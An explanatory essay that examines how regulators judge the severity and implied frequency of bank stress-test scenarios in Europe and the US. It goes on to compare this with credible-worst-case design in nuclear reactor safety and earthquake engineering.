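The 2020 scenario scored about 0.81 and the 2021 scenario slightly more. The score jumped to about 0.93 in 2023 and fell to about 0.90 in 2025. These scores correspond to a single shock of roughly 7 standard deviations for 2020, 11 for 2023 and 10 for 2025.

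A shock of 10 standard deviations would practically never happen under a normal model. The adverse scenario spreads the strain over many shocks. Moving all 96 by about one standard deviation each gives the same score, but that is still extraordinarily unlikely if the shocks are independent. The score is so extreme partly because it covers the whole path of every variable in every quarter. It is closer to the probability of one detailed path than to the probability of a recession at least that bad, so nobody should convert it into a return period.

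To interpret the scores, Figueres and colleagues cite an earlier study that judged a scenario scoring 0.83 to be unlikely but not completely implausible. They treat 0.8 as a sensible minimum for a "severe, but plausible" scenario but don't propose a maximum. The metric can therefore indicate that a scenario is too mild, but showing that one is too far-fetched requires a further judgment about likelihood.

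### Growth-at-risk

Growth-at-risk does produce a frequency, but only for GDP. It is the growth rate that an economy has a small chosen chance, usually 5% or 10%, of falling below. *Assessing macro-financial risks* (Iseringhausen, 2026) describes a version from the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, that estimates how changes in financial conditions affect the risks to growth. These risks vary significantly between member states.

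The usual tool is quantile regression. An ordinary regression draws a line through the middle of the data, whereas a quantile regression for the 10th percentile draws one with about a tenth of the outcomes below it. It pushes the line down by counting an error nine times as much when growth is below the line as when growth is the same distance above it. Economists use this method because financial stress tends to make bad outcomes much worse without changing good ones much, and an average would hide that.

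Figueres and colleagues build an index of financial stress from 13 market indicators and estimate how it relates to growth from 2000 to 2024. They then calculate the index for the adverse scenario and predict the 5th, 10th and 20th percentiles of GDP at that level of stress. GDP falls into this lower tail in both the 2023 and 2025 scenarios, and falls further into it in the 2025 scenario.

If A is the scenario's turmoil in financial markets and B its fall in GDP, this test concerns $P(B \mid A)$, how well the recession fits the turmoil. It leaves out $P(A)$, the chance of the turmoil, so it can't give the likelihood of the whole scenario.

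Another of their models accounts for debt. When households and firms owe a lot, smaller shocks can cause a deep recession. This risk had fallen by 2025, so a recession as deep as the one in that year's scenario would have taken larger shocks. On this measure too, the 2025 scenario was the most severe.

### Which side of the 10th percentile?

Dallari and Gattini (2024), economists at the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, estimated how likely the scenarios' recessions were given the actual state of the economy at the time. In *Macrofinancial stress-testing*, they used data from 1986 onwards to forecast euro area growth over the three years of each test. They took the median result from four models, ranging from one with only GDP and financial stress to one that also included interest rates, credit, house prices and several other variables.

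| Test | Growth over three years in the adverse scenario | 10th percentile of forecast growth | Chance of growth worse than the scenario | The same chance, using earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | −2.1% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| 2016 | −1.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2018 | −2.4% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| 2021 | −3.6% | −3.0% | 8.5% | 83.1% |
| 2023 | −5.9% | −2.6% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 2025 | −6.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

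The fourth column uses data up to the last quarter before the year of the test (mid-2024 for the 2025 test). On those figures, all six scenarios are worse than the 10th percentile, though the 2021 scenario is only just below it. Each probability covers a three-year period, so if successive periods are independent, 1.7% corresponds to a return period of about 175 years, close to the insurer's 1 in 200.

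Dallari and Gattini note that the chance of a worse outcome is always above zero, and take this as a sign that the scenarios are plausible as well as severe. But any scenario would pass this test, because their model uses a skewed t distribution for growth, which gives some probability to every possible fall in GDP, including one of 50%.

The small percentages are also weakly supported. To keep the estimates stable, Dallari and Gattini estimated no percentile below the 10th. Probabilities below 10%, including the 1.7%, come from the shape of the curve they fitted to the estimated percentiles. The 39 years from 1986 to 2024 contain only 13 separate three-year periods, so the data provide little evidence about an event with a 1.7% chance, which would occur about once in 59 such periods.

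The models don't have a great record three years ahead either. The simplest one gave nearly the same forecast every year and missed the depth of recessions. The largest did better on the early 1990s and on 2007–2013, but gave false alarms in the early 2000s and in 2017.

The revised version of *How severe are European regulatory stress test scenarios?* (Dallari and Gattini, 2026) finds that the EBA's adverse scenarios consistently lie below the 10th percentile except in 2021 and 2023. The first version put the chance of growth worse than the 2023 scenario at 2.4%. The new finding implies a chance of roughly 10% or more, although the scenario itself had not changed.

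### What the frequency is relative to

A scenario's severity implies a frequency only for a given model, data period and starting point. The choice of model matters enough to change the ranking of the 2023 and 2025 scenarios. The divergence metric and the historical score rank 2023 as more severe, but the ECB's version of growth-at-risk ranks 2025 as more severe, as do both versions of Dallari and Gattini's study.

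This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the measures concern different things. The divergence metric covers eight variables and measures how far the scenario is from that year's baseline. Growth-at-risk covers GDP and allows for the state of the economy. Financial stress was already high in 2022, so the growth-at-risk model expected a wider range of bad outcomes in the years that followed, and the 2023 scenario stood out less. (The banks' results don't settle the matter. The EBA found that they lost less capital in 2025 than in 2023, but that depends on what they had lent and to whom.)

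The choice of data is harder to defend on principle, since nobody knows which past decades the next one will resemble. The data for the ECB's growth-at-risk model start in 2000, and those for the first version of Dallari and Gattini's model start in 1986. The dataset for a retitled version of the study, *How Severe Are Euro Area Regulatory Stress Test Scenarios?* (Dallari, 2026), goes back to 1980. The longer period includes the recession of the early 1980s, but it requires substitutes for missing data, such as American share prices converted into euros for the years before the European index begins. Choices like these could move a scenario across the 10th percentile.

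The starting point made the largest difference, in the 2021 test. When Dallari and Gattini used figures from the last quarter of 2020, the chance of growth worse than the scenario was 8.5%. When they used the average of the first three quarters instead, it was 83.1%, because those quarters included the collapse in output during the first lockdowns. Depending on the starting point, the same scenario was either a fairly severe recession or better than the model's median forecast. The economy grew strongly in 2021 and 2022. In the other five tests, the choice of quarters moved the estimate by less than one percentage point, so the estimate may be steady enough to give the right order of magnitude in ordinary times, but perhaps not in a crisis.

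Dallari and Gattini would like regulators to bring their scenarios closer to measures like growth-at-risk, partly to avoid excessive pessimism. If the EBA had simply adopted the 10th percentile in 2014, the economy would have grown by 3.4% over three years in its "adverse" scenario. In 2021 it would have had to choose between a fall of 3% and one of 6.5%, depending on which quarters of 2020 it thought were the better guide.

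## How bank regulators choose how severe a scenario should be

The Federal Reserve has considered setting the severity of its stress scenario by percentile, as Dallari and Gattini would like European regulators to do, and has decided against it. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), its proposal to revise the rules for designing scenarios, gives three reasons. A scenario chosen by percentile might not include a recession. Officials would find it hard to choose between a 5% tail and a 1% tail, because people think of a bad economy in terms such as 10% unemployment, not distance from a forecast. The severity of a given percentile would also depend on the model.

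These are reasons not to start from a probability. The Federal Reserve instead uses a "recession approach", which models scenarios on the severe American recessions since the Second World War. But those recessions also have a frequency, which anyone using this approach can calculate.

### Rules built from past recessions

Unemployment comes first. In the scenario it rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters, or to 10%, whichever is higher. If $u_0$ is the starting rate and $r$ the rise that officials pick, the peak is

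$$u_{\text{peak}} = \max(10\%,\; u_0 + r), \qquad 3 \le r \le 5$$

The range for $r$ comes from past severe recessions, which the Federal Reserve defines as those in which output fell by at least 2.5% or unemployment rose by at least 3 percentage points. It describes 10% as the average peak unemployment rate in such recessions, which is a little high. Durdu, Edge and Schwindt (2017), in *Measuring the Severity of Stress-Test Scenarios*, list four severe recessions between 1957 and 2009, with peaks of 7.4%, 8.9%, 10.7% and 9.9%. The average is 9.2%, or 9.8% without the first.

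The rule for house prices cuts their ratio to income per person by 25%, or to its 2012 low, whichever is the larger drop. The 25% is the average of three national housing slumps since 1980, in which the ratio fell by about 16%, 17% and 41%. Only the last slump was as bad as the average. The Federal Reserve admits that this slump dominates the figure, but points out that regional busts in Texas, New England and California also brought steep falls and set off local banking crises.

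Under the proposed rule, share prices fall by 50% plus half of their gain in the previous year, up to a maximum fall of 60%. If they lost value in the previous year, the fall is 50% minus half of that loss, down to a minimum of 40%. Output, inflation and short-term interest rates come from a model that takes the path of unemployment as given.

In the 2026 scenario, unemployment started at 4.5%. Adding 3 to 5 points would have raised it to 7.5–9.5%, so the 10% floor applied and the rise became 5.5 points. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) gives the final values, which resemble those of the 2007–09 crisis.

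| | 2026 scenario | 2007–09 crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in unemployment | 5.5 points, to 10% | 5.1 points, to 9.9% |
| Fall in output | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| Fall in house prices | 30% | 30% |
| Fall in share prices | 58% | 48% |
| Peak gap between yields on medium-grade company bonds and government bonds | 5.7 points | 6.0 points |
| Peak of the VIX, an index of expected share price swings | 72 | 81 |

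### How often the copied recessions happen

The Federal Reserve uses the frequency of severe recessions to decide how severe some of its loss estimates should be. One of its models estimates the distribution of losses that banks' trading desks would suffer if companies and governments defaulted on their bonds, and the Federal Reserve has to choose which percentile of that distribution to use. Its *Supervisory Stress Test Model Documentation Market Risk Models* (2025) reports nine recessions in the 60 years from 1956 to 2015, four of them severe. That is one severe recession every 15 years, and since $1 - 4/60 \approx 0.93$, the Federal Reserve uses the 93rd percentile. Its model for operational losses, such as those from fraud, uses the same percentile for the same reason.

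So although the regulator declined to choose its recession by probability, it has still turned "severe recession" into a frequency, which it uses to calculate losses. This doesn't prove that officials had 1 in 15 in mind when they wrote the unemployment rule, because they published that rule in 2013 and didn't adopt the 93rd percentile until 2015.

The conversion also applies a chance per year, four in 60, to the default model's losses, which cover nine quarters. A loss with a 7% chance in each nine-quarter period occurs about once in 32 years, not once in 15. If severe recessions start in one year out of 15, the chance that one starts within a given nine quarters is about 14%, which would correspond to the 86th percentile. The loss level the Federal Reserve chose is therefore about twice as rare as its explanation suggests.

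The recession in the main scenario is even rarer, because it is worse than a typical severe recession. The rough frequencies below come from counting the recessions in Durdu and colleagues' table by how much unemployment rose. The last column adds the Covid recession of 2020, when the quarterly average unemployment rate jumped by about 9 points.

| Rise in unemployment of at least | Recessions, 1956–2015 | Frequency | Frequency with Covid, 1956–2025 |
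|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4 | 1 in 15 years | 1 in 14 years |
| 4 points | 2 | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 23 years |
| 5 points | 1 | 1 in 60 years | 1 in 35 years |
| 5.5 points | 0 | none in 60 years | 1 in 70 years |

The permitted range of 3 to 5 points thus covers events that differ in frequency by a factor of four, or two and a half if Covid is included. The 2026 scenario's rise of 5.5 points is larger than in any recession in the original 60 years. The Federal Reserve leaves Covid out when it explains the range, calling it a "unique" episode that future tests are unlikely to follow closely. The exclusion may be sensible, since the government paid many people's wages and the economy recovered fast, but it removes the only rise of at least 5.5 points from the record.

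All of these figures are very imprecise. If severe recessions arrive independently at a constant rate, four in 60 years is consistent (at 95% confidence) with a rate anywhere from one in 6 years to one in 55. *Determining the Severity of Macroeconomic Stress Scenarios*, by Yuen at the New York Fed, gives a simpler example. Someone might call the 2008 recession a 1-in-80-year event because it was the worst in 80 years. If another as bad came within the next ten years, the estimate would change to 1 in 45 years.

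American supervisors once published probabilities, in the first big stress test in early 2009. They gave a roughly 10% chance that average unemployment in 2010 would be at least as high as in their adverse scenario, and a 10% chance that house prices would be 10% below the baseline by 2010. Yuen thinks such figures rest mostly on judgment, and asks why a commercial forecaster gave the severe scenario of 2013 a 4% chance instead of 10%.

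The 2009 scenario soon looked mild. It assumed unemployment would reach 8.9% at the end of that year, but the actual rate was already 8.5% in March and peaked at 10% in October. The 10% probability estimate was for 2010, so these figures don't refute it, but the Federal Reserve now cites the episode as a reason to let scenarios go beyond the historical record. Before the crisis, banks had also used scenarios that were too mild, and on a larger scale. Yuen quotes the Basel Committee's finding that directors and senior managers often regarded extreme scenarios "as implausible".

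### Scoring a scenario against 2008

A regulator can also compare a scenario's severity with that of past recessions without estimating the scenario's frequency. Durdu and colleagues, all then at the Federal Reserve, did this with a scale similar to the ECB's historical score. Their scale gives the average mild recession a score of 0 and 2007–09 a score of 100. Output fell by 0.6% in the average mild recession and by 4.2% in 2007–09, so the 4.6% fall in the 2026 scenario scores 111. The scenario's rise in unemployment scores 113 and its peak unemployment rate scores 103, so the average for the real economy is 109, slightly worse than 2007–09.

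Yuen applied a modified version to earlier scenarios. It measures each variable's average change over nine quarters, sets no change at 0 and the 2008 recession at 100, and caps each variable's score at 100. The 2011 scenario scored 26, the 2012 scenario 83 and the 2013 scenario 85. All three look milder than 2008, but without the cap the 2013 scenario would score 107. Its share prices averaged 41% below their starting level, compared with 25% in the recession, but the cap gives both a score of 100.

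Yuen warns of "pseudo-accuracy" in measuring severity and prefers simply to rank scenarios. A ranking avoids that problem, but a bank can't use it to judge whether the mildest scenario is too mild.

### What "severe" means in the market shock

Banks with large trading businesses face a further test, the global market shock, a set of more than 20,000 sudden changes in the prices of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. Officials first write several stories about how markets might seize up and describe each with a handful of "primary" variables, such as the S&P 500 share index, the dollar's rate against the euro and the price of energy. Models based on past periods of stress then fill in the rest. Senior officials choose one of the resulting scenarios.

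The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Documentation Final 2026 Global Market Shock Component* (2026) matches five words describing the size of a primary shock to percentiles of past price changes. The table below adds what each word implies over time, counting only moves in the harmful direction.

| Word | Place in the historical record | A one-month shock this bad comes | A three-month shock this bad comes |
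|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 15th to 85th percentile | more than once in 7 months | more than once in 20 months |
| Moderate | out to the 5th or 95th | every 7 to 20 months | every 20 months to 5 years |
| Large | out to the 1st or 99th | every 20 months to 8 years | every 5 to 25 years |
| Severe | from there to the worst on record | less than once in 8 years | less than once in 25 years |
| Unprecedented | beyond the worst on record | never so far | never so far |

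A 1-in-100 month happens about once every 8 years, and a 1-in-100 quarter once every 25 years. The Federal Reserve measures shocks to shares, government bonds, currencies and commodities over one month, and shocks to company bonds and mortgage securities over three, because banks need longer to sell those in a crisis. The same word therefore describes a rarer event in the company bond market than in the stock market.

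These return periods are right only if the months are independent, which they aren't. If analysts start a new four-week window every week, a one-day crash shows up in four of them. Severe months also cluster within crises. Forty years contain 480 months, and 1% of those is about five. If all five fell within two crises, a crisis with a "severe" month came once every 20 years, even though such months averaged one every 8 years. The problem is worse with short records. Twenty-five years of data contain only 100 separate quarters, so the whole "severe" band for a three-month shock would rest on a single quarter.

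The words are guidance, and officials can adjust the figures afterwards, for instance to avoid a large fall in interest rates when rates are already close to zero. If an important shock goes beyond the historical record, staff have to flag it and justify its plausibility by pointing to current conditions and the scenario's story. They don't have to estimate its probability. But requiring special justification for "unprecedented" shocks treats past frequency as the normal test of plausibility.

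### The dispute over combined shocks

The likelihood of a combination of shocks depends on how closely the variables move together, so percentiles for single variables aren't enough to determine it. Two shocks that each occur in 1% of months would coincide about once every 8 years if they always occurred together, but less than once every 800 years if they were independent.

This was the main complaint about the market shock when the Federal Reserve put its 2026 scenarios out for comment in October 2025. The proposed shock combined high inflation with recession, somewhat like the oil crisis of the 1970s. Interest rates and commodity prices rose, while shares and company bonds lost value. One commenter objected that these shocks had never all happened at once, and asked for a coherent and plausible combination.

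The Federal Reserve replied that a plausible scenario may combine stresses that have never coincided, because the future need not repeat the past. This is right in principle, since a test confined to past combinations would have missed every crisis that combined old troubles in a new way. But the Federal Reserve still cut the scenario's rise in oil prices from 77% to 27.9%. It said there was more historical support for the smaller rise alongside the planned shock to company bonds, which widened the gap between their yields and those of government bonds by 3.5 percentage points. In the 2007–09 crisis, oil prices had risen by more than 20% while that gap widened by more than 3.5 points.

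Officials thus treated the historical record as evidence of "joint plausibility", though they denied it was the only evidence. They also said that the change would not materially affect the overall severity of the test. So they replaced one way of producing large losses with another that had more historical support, much as Deo recommends, and no one involved had to state a probability.

The market shock still fits awkwardly with the rest of the test. Interest rates fall almost to zero in the main scenario but rise sharply in the market shock. The Federal Reserve adds the losses from both, and its policy allows for the two to move in different directions. The sum is easier to defend as a cautious total than as the result of a single plausible event, although one can invent a story in which rates jump and then collapse.

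The banks had less success with the main scenario. A commenter called it too severe and wanted the rise in company bond yields, relative to government bonds, held to 3.5 percentage points, but the final figure was 4.7. The fall in share prices grew from 54% in the proposal to 58% in the final version. GARP (2026), a body for risk professionals, reported that six trade associations had praised the Federal Reserve for publishing the scenarios but had warned against leaving it too much discretion.

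### Testing the industry's figures

The most detailed criticism of the market shock came from SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms and banks, whose members would hold less capital if the test were milder. In *Assessing the Empirical Validity of the Federal Reserve’s 2026 Global Market Shock* (2025), SIFMA examined eight of the proposed shocks and found that most exceeded the 99th percentile of past changes. It contrasted this with the 93rd percentile used in the default model, and suggested that the market shock use a percentile below the 93rd, such as the 90th.

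The percentiles can't be compared directly because they cover different lengths of time. A 99th-percentile shock happens about once every 8 years if measured over one month, and about once every 25 years if measured over three. The 93rd-percentile loss in the default model happens about once every 32 years. By this measure the default model has the harsher standard, although a shock well beyond the 99th percentile could be rarer than that loss. A 90th-percentile shock over one month would happen roughly every ten months, which is too often for a stress test.

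SIFMA also found the date when each market had a shock of about the proposed size. The dates were scattered, so it concluded that severe shocks in different markets don't coincide and that their correlation should be "near zero". But two markets can crash together without either shock matching the proposed size. SIFMA's best match for the shock to A-rated company bonds ended on 23 March 2020, the day American share prices hit their Covid low. A better test would count how often several markets had shocks above a high percentile in the same month.

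SIFMA argues more convincingly that the full combination is rarer than any one of its parts. This is especially true of a crash in which government bonds also lose value, because investors usually rush to buy them during a panic, as they did in 2008.

An older complaint, made in Sean Campbell's *Bank Stress Test Severity* (2018), was that output in the main scenario fell further than history would suggest, even if the path of unemployment was reasonable. Campbell wrote the paper for the Financial Services Forum, which represents the heads of the eight largest American financial institutions. He found that in past American recessions, a one-point rise in unemployment in a quarter went with 1.31 points less growth. In the Federal Reserve's scenarios from 2011 to 2018, it went with 1.93 points less.

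This point about hidden severity was fair, because a regulator can choose a 1-in-30-year rise in unemployment and then make the scenario much rarer by adding an unusually deep fall in output. The point is weaker now because the ratio of the fall in output to the rise in unemployment in the 2026 scenario is 0.84, close to the ratio in 2007–09. Output fell by 4.2% then and unemployment rose by 5.1 percentage points, a ratio of 0.82.

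### Harsher scenarios in good times

The 10% floor makes the scenario harsher when the economy is doing well. If unemployment starts at 4%, it has to rise by 6 points, but if it starts at 9%, a rise of 3 points is enough. Officials also lean towards the top of the range when they think risks are building up in the financial system, and towards the bottom when banks have already taken their losses.

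The proposed rule for share prices works in a similar way. Suppose an index stood at 100 a year ago. If it has since risen to 120, the rule cuts it by 60%, to 48. If it has fallen to 80, the rule cuts it by 40%, also to 48. The rule therefore keeps the final level close to half of last year's by varying the size of the crash.

One reason for this design is that the Federal Reserve wants its scenarios to avoid adding to economic swings, though it doesn't aim to use them to offset existing ones. Banks lose money in recessions, and if a stress test then became harsher, they would have to find more capital at the worst moment and might cut lending to sound borrowers. Defenders of the neutrality claim can fairly say that the choice of severity depends partly on the test's effect on the economy, not only on how likely the scenario is.

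The other reason to make scenarios harsher in a strong economy, Durdu and colleagues argue, is that weaknesses build up then and raise the risk of a severe downturn. Suppose a 5-point rise in unemployment normally has a 1% chance of happening in a year. Suppose also that late in a boom its chance rises to 2%, and a 6-point rise has a 1% chance. A regulator who then switches from 5 points to 6 keeps the likelihood at 1%, but someone who counts past recessions without allowing for the boom will think the regulator has chosen a rarer event.

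How severe a scenario looks also depends on whether unemployment is measured by its rise or its level. A rise from 4% to 10% is larger than in any recession between 1957 and 2009, although unemployment has reached 10% before. A rise from 9% to 12% is ordinary for a severe recession, but 12% is higher than any level in that period. Durdu and colleagues therefore include both measures in their index. They found that the severity of the real-economy part of the scenarios stayed close to the 2007–09 benchmark from 2013 to 2015, then rose above it in 2016 and 2017, when unemployment had fallen far enough for the 10% floor to matter.

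Judgments about plausibility limit the range whatever the state of the economy. The Federal Reserve says the upper ends of its ranges reflect "the most severe plausible realizations of the variable", and the lower ends reflect the least stress that people would find credible. It also expects to revise the ranges if new events change the historical record. For instance, it would consider a harsher rule if house prices fell far below their 2012 low relative to incomes. One would expect this if officials set the severity partly from evidence about what can happen and how often.

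The Federal Reserve (2026) made the design policy final when it approved its stress test reforms in September. In *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, 鲍 reported that the final rules largely match the 2025 proposals and update the framework for designing scenarios. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year, and the larger loss will count. For any given bank, that loss is at least as rare as the loss from either shock. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test.

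### Europe and Britain

The EU relies more on fresh judgment for each test. The ESRB builds its adverse scenario around a story about current risks, such as a trade war. This makes it easier to test for a new danger, but harder for an outsider to tell why the recession isn't deeper or milder. After the EU's 2018 test, European auditors complained that its assumptions were milder than the 2007–09 crisis. They were using a past crisis as the standard for severity, as the American rules do.

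The Bank of England also uses judgment and gives no return period. Campbell found that the relationship between unemployment and growth was closer to history in its scenarios than in the American ones. In both the Bank's scenarios and past British recessions, each extra percentage point of unemployment went with about 1.3 points less growth. This similarity doesn't show how often recessions as deep as those in the scenarios occur.

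Insurance regulators in both places are more explicit, requiring insurers to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. The imaginary coastal insurer failed to meet this standard. Regulators can therefore write a frequency into law, but insurers still have to estimate how large that loss would be, often from much less than 200 years of data.

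## Credible worst cases in nuclear, dam and earthquake engineering

Engineers had to decide what a reactor, a dam or a building near a fault should withstand long before anyone could calculate a 1-in-200-year event for such structures. Many designed for the worst event they considered credible, or for the worst that nature could produce. The second standard would be an exception to the argument about severity if engineers knew nature's limit.

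### The maximum credible accident

In the late 1940s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, relied on distance for safety. Its advisers, led by the physicist Edward Teller, wanted empty land around every reactor, out to a radius that grew with its power:

$$\text{radius in miles} = 0.01 \sqrt{\text{power in kilowatts}}$$

Under the rule, a 250-megawatt reactor needed 5 miles of land on every side. A large modern one, producing about 3,000 megawatts of heat, would need 17. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history written for the US nuclear regulator, reports that the advisers argued they knew too little to recommend less. But the rule proved unworkable even at Hanford, the huge, isolated site where the government made plutonium for bombs.

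Nuclear engineers came to rely on the "maximum credible accident", later called the design-basis accident. A designer listed the failures that could credibly lead to a large release of radiation, such as a burst cooling pipe or a loss of outside power, and gave the plant safety systems to cope with them. Designers did not have to plan for a meteor strike, which they considered possible but not credible. They knew how a meteor could wreck a reactor, so by "not credible" they must have meant that the accident was too rare to plan for.

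In 1961 the AEC invited comments on a draft reactor-siting rule that used the same idea. The replies are collected in *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961). A research project at the University of Michigan Law School found it hard to see how anyone could identify a "maximum believable accident" precisely enough, and added that for some reactors, milder but more likely accidents might matter more. Oak Ridge National Laboratory noted that under the draft, even accidents "not normally considered credible" must not kill a catastrophic number of people. It asked the AEC to define the incredible accident that designers would now have to consider. A Japanese industry group thought a single numerical rule could cover every reactor only by assuming an accident close to the theoretical upper limit, which would be too rigid for reactors with improved safety designs.

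### How unlikely was "incredible"?

A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) estimated that a major accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. After polling experts, the AEC put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. Some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that somebody could know it.

An attempt to update the study in the mid-1960s produced widely different estimates of the chance of a major accident. One implied an accident in every 500 years of reactor operation, or two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC published neither, as Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021).

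For a while, engineers counted on the containment building, the strong shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity whatever happened inside. If it always did, nobody needed to know how often reactors would melt down. In 1966, experts reviewing two large new plants realised that molten fuel might break through the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge, later wrote that the industry could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue that it was extremely improbable, and so reactor safety became "probabilistic".

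Regulators now began to attach numbers to "not credible". The AEC left the worst class of accidents out of its environmental reviews because it judged their probability to be 1 in 100 million. Reactor manufacturers also wanted to exclude accidents in which the emergency shutdown system failed when needed. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated in 1969 that these systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts. Since each plant had an upset requiring a shutdown about once a year, his estimate implied about one such failure a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion.

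Those two estimates differ by a factor of about 400 billion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, accused the company of using "fake probabilities". Other experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Arguing only about whether the failure was "credible" would have hidden the size of the disagreement.

### Farmer's curve and the Reactor Safety Study

The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer thought that choosing a few design-basis accidents was arbitrary. In 1967 he proposed that engineers consider the whole range of accidents and plot each one on a graph, with the amount of radioactive iodine released along one axis and the frequency along the other. A line across the graph showed the highest acceptable frequency $f$ for a release of size $R$. Over most of its length,

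$$f \propto R^{-1.5}$$

so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. If Farmer had cared only about the average amount released, ten times as rare would have been enough. He made the line steeper because he believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Engineers using his graph don't have to declare any accident incredible, but they do have to estimate how often each one happens.

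The AEC tried to do this for American reactors in 1972. It hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, whose team of 60 spent three years and about $4 million on the work. They used event trees, which start from a failure such as a leak and branch according to whether each safety system works, and fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to its parts.

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak each year, and two backup pumps that each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. After a leak, the fuel melts only if both pumps fail. If they fail independently, the chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year. If one in ten pump failures instead has a cause that disables both, such as a maintenance error, a meltdown is about 11 times as likely. Analysts who overlook shared causes can get probabilities that are far too small, and the AEC blamed this for the errors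 in the estimates of the 1960s.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for a fleet of 100 reactors. The estimate depended almost entirely on the study's event trees and fault trees. American commercial reactors of the type studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, which could establish (at 95% confidence) only that the rate was below about 1 in 67 per reactor per year.

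The study also found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than a break in a large cooling pipe, the classic design-basis accident, because they were more likely. Engineers had focused on the large break because it was the most severe accident they found credible, and had neglected the smaller leaks. Such a leak occurred in March 1979 at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, when a relief valve stuck open after a maintenance error had put the backup pumps out of action, and part of the core melted.

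In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but found that the team had badly understated the uncertainty in its estimates and had not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Rasmussen's team also had to judge what was too unlikely to matter. They concluded that a rupture of the steel vessel around the core was so unlikely that it added nothing to the overall risk. But they based this conclusion on an estimate of the likelihood, and critics could challenge that estimate.

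### Choosing an earthquake

Engineers can assess earthquakes by either method. For a deterministic study, they pick a fault near the site, the magnitude of an earthquake on it, and the distance from the site to the rupture. They then use a model to predict how hard the ground will shake. Earthquakes of the same size and distance can shake similar sites very differently, so the model gives a range of values, and the engineers must also choose one.

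*Seismic Hazard with Deterministic Maximum Limits* (Bradley, 2025) uses the example of Otira, a village beside New Zealand's Alpine Fault. For a major rupture there, the median prediction for peak ground acceleration is 0.75 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. The 84th percentile is 1.22 g and the 98th is 1.99 g. Engineers normally use the 84th percentile, which is one standard deviation above the median on a logarithmic scale. Bradley finds no better reason for this choice than custom. Its defenders consider the median too weak, because half of all such earthquakes would exceed it, and the 98th percentile too cautious.

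The chosen percentile is a probability given that the earthquake happens, but engineers use it to set the level of shaking that a building must withstand, which leaves out the strongest 16% of outcomes. The table shows how often shaking from one fault alone would exceed each level.

| Design level | Chance that a rupture exceeds it | Return period if the fault ruptures every 500 years | Return period if it ruptures every 5,000 years |
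|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 84th percentile | 16% | 3,100 years | 31,000 years |
| 98th percentile | 2.3% | 22,000 years | 220,000 years |

Two engineers can both follow the custom of using the 84th percentile, yet one's building will be ten times as likely as the other's to experience shaking stronger than it was designed for.

A probabilistic study repeats this calculation for every rupture that could affect the site and adds up the results. If $\lambda_i$ is the number of times a year that rupture $i$ happens on average, the yearly rate of shaking stronger than $a$ is

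$$\lambda(a) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, P(\text{shaking} > a \mid \text{rupture } i)$$

At Otira, the full sum gives the 84th-percentile acceleration a return period of about 1,000 years, and about 1,600 years for the slow swaying that matters to tall buildings. Moving from the median to the 98th percentile lowers the frequency of exceedance by a factor of about 15.

Likelihood also affects the choice of fault. A moderate earthquake on an unknown fault directly under a building could shake it harder than a huge one some distance away, but deterministic studies for building codes leave out the moderate one, presumably because engineers think it too unlikely. In 2010 and 2011, three earthquakes struck Christchurch on faults that the national model did not include individually. The shaking was stronger than engineers expected from the big known faults in the mountains. It also exceeded the 500-year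 design level for ordinary buildings, even though the probabilistic model included a general allowance for unmapped faults.

### Are the two methods opposites?

In 2002 the engineer Julian Bommer argued in *Deterministic Vs. Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment* that the division between deterministic and probabilistic methods was exaggerated. Many real assessments combined the two, and even the usual deterministic study made a probabilistic choice when it used the 84th percentile of ground motion. He also thought loyalty to one method kept engineers from choosing whatever suited the project and the available data.

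Krinitzsky (1995), in *Deterministic versus probabilistic seismic hazard analysis for critical structures*, argued that the greatest weakness of the probabilistic method was the Gutenberg–Richter relation, a rule of thumb that earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. If a region has had ten earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in a century, the rule predicts one of magnitude 7 or more every 1,000 years, a rate that can't be confirmed from a century of records. Krinitzsky concluded that the deterministic method was better for critical projects because it avoided this defect.

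Defenders of deterministic limits in building codes add that the limits apply near very active faults, which geologists can easily identify. They think geologists can also determine the typical magnitude of a fault's earthquakes with reasonable certainty, and that a building designed for the 84th percentile of shaking from an earthquake of that size should survive without a catastrophe.

Krinitzsky's objection is a good reason to distrust a return period of 10,000 years. An engineer who designs for magnitude 8 on a known fault doesn't need to say whether it ruptures every 300 years or every 3,000, but she still has to decide which faults to leave out and how much of the range of shaking to cover. Bradley replies that critics blame the probabilistic method for the assumptions people feed into it. Adding up the possibilities is sound arithmetic, even if some of the rates are poor guesses.

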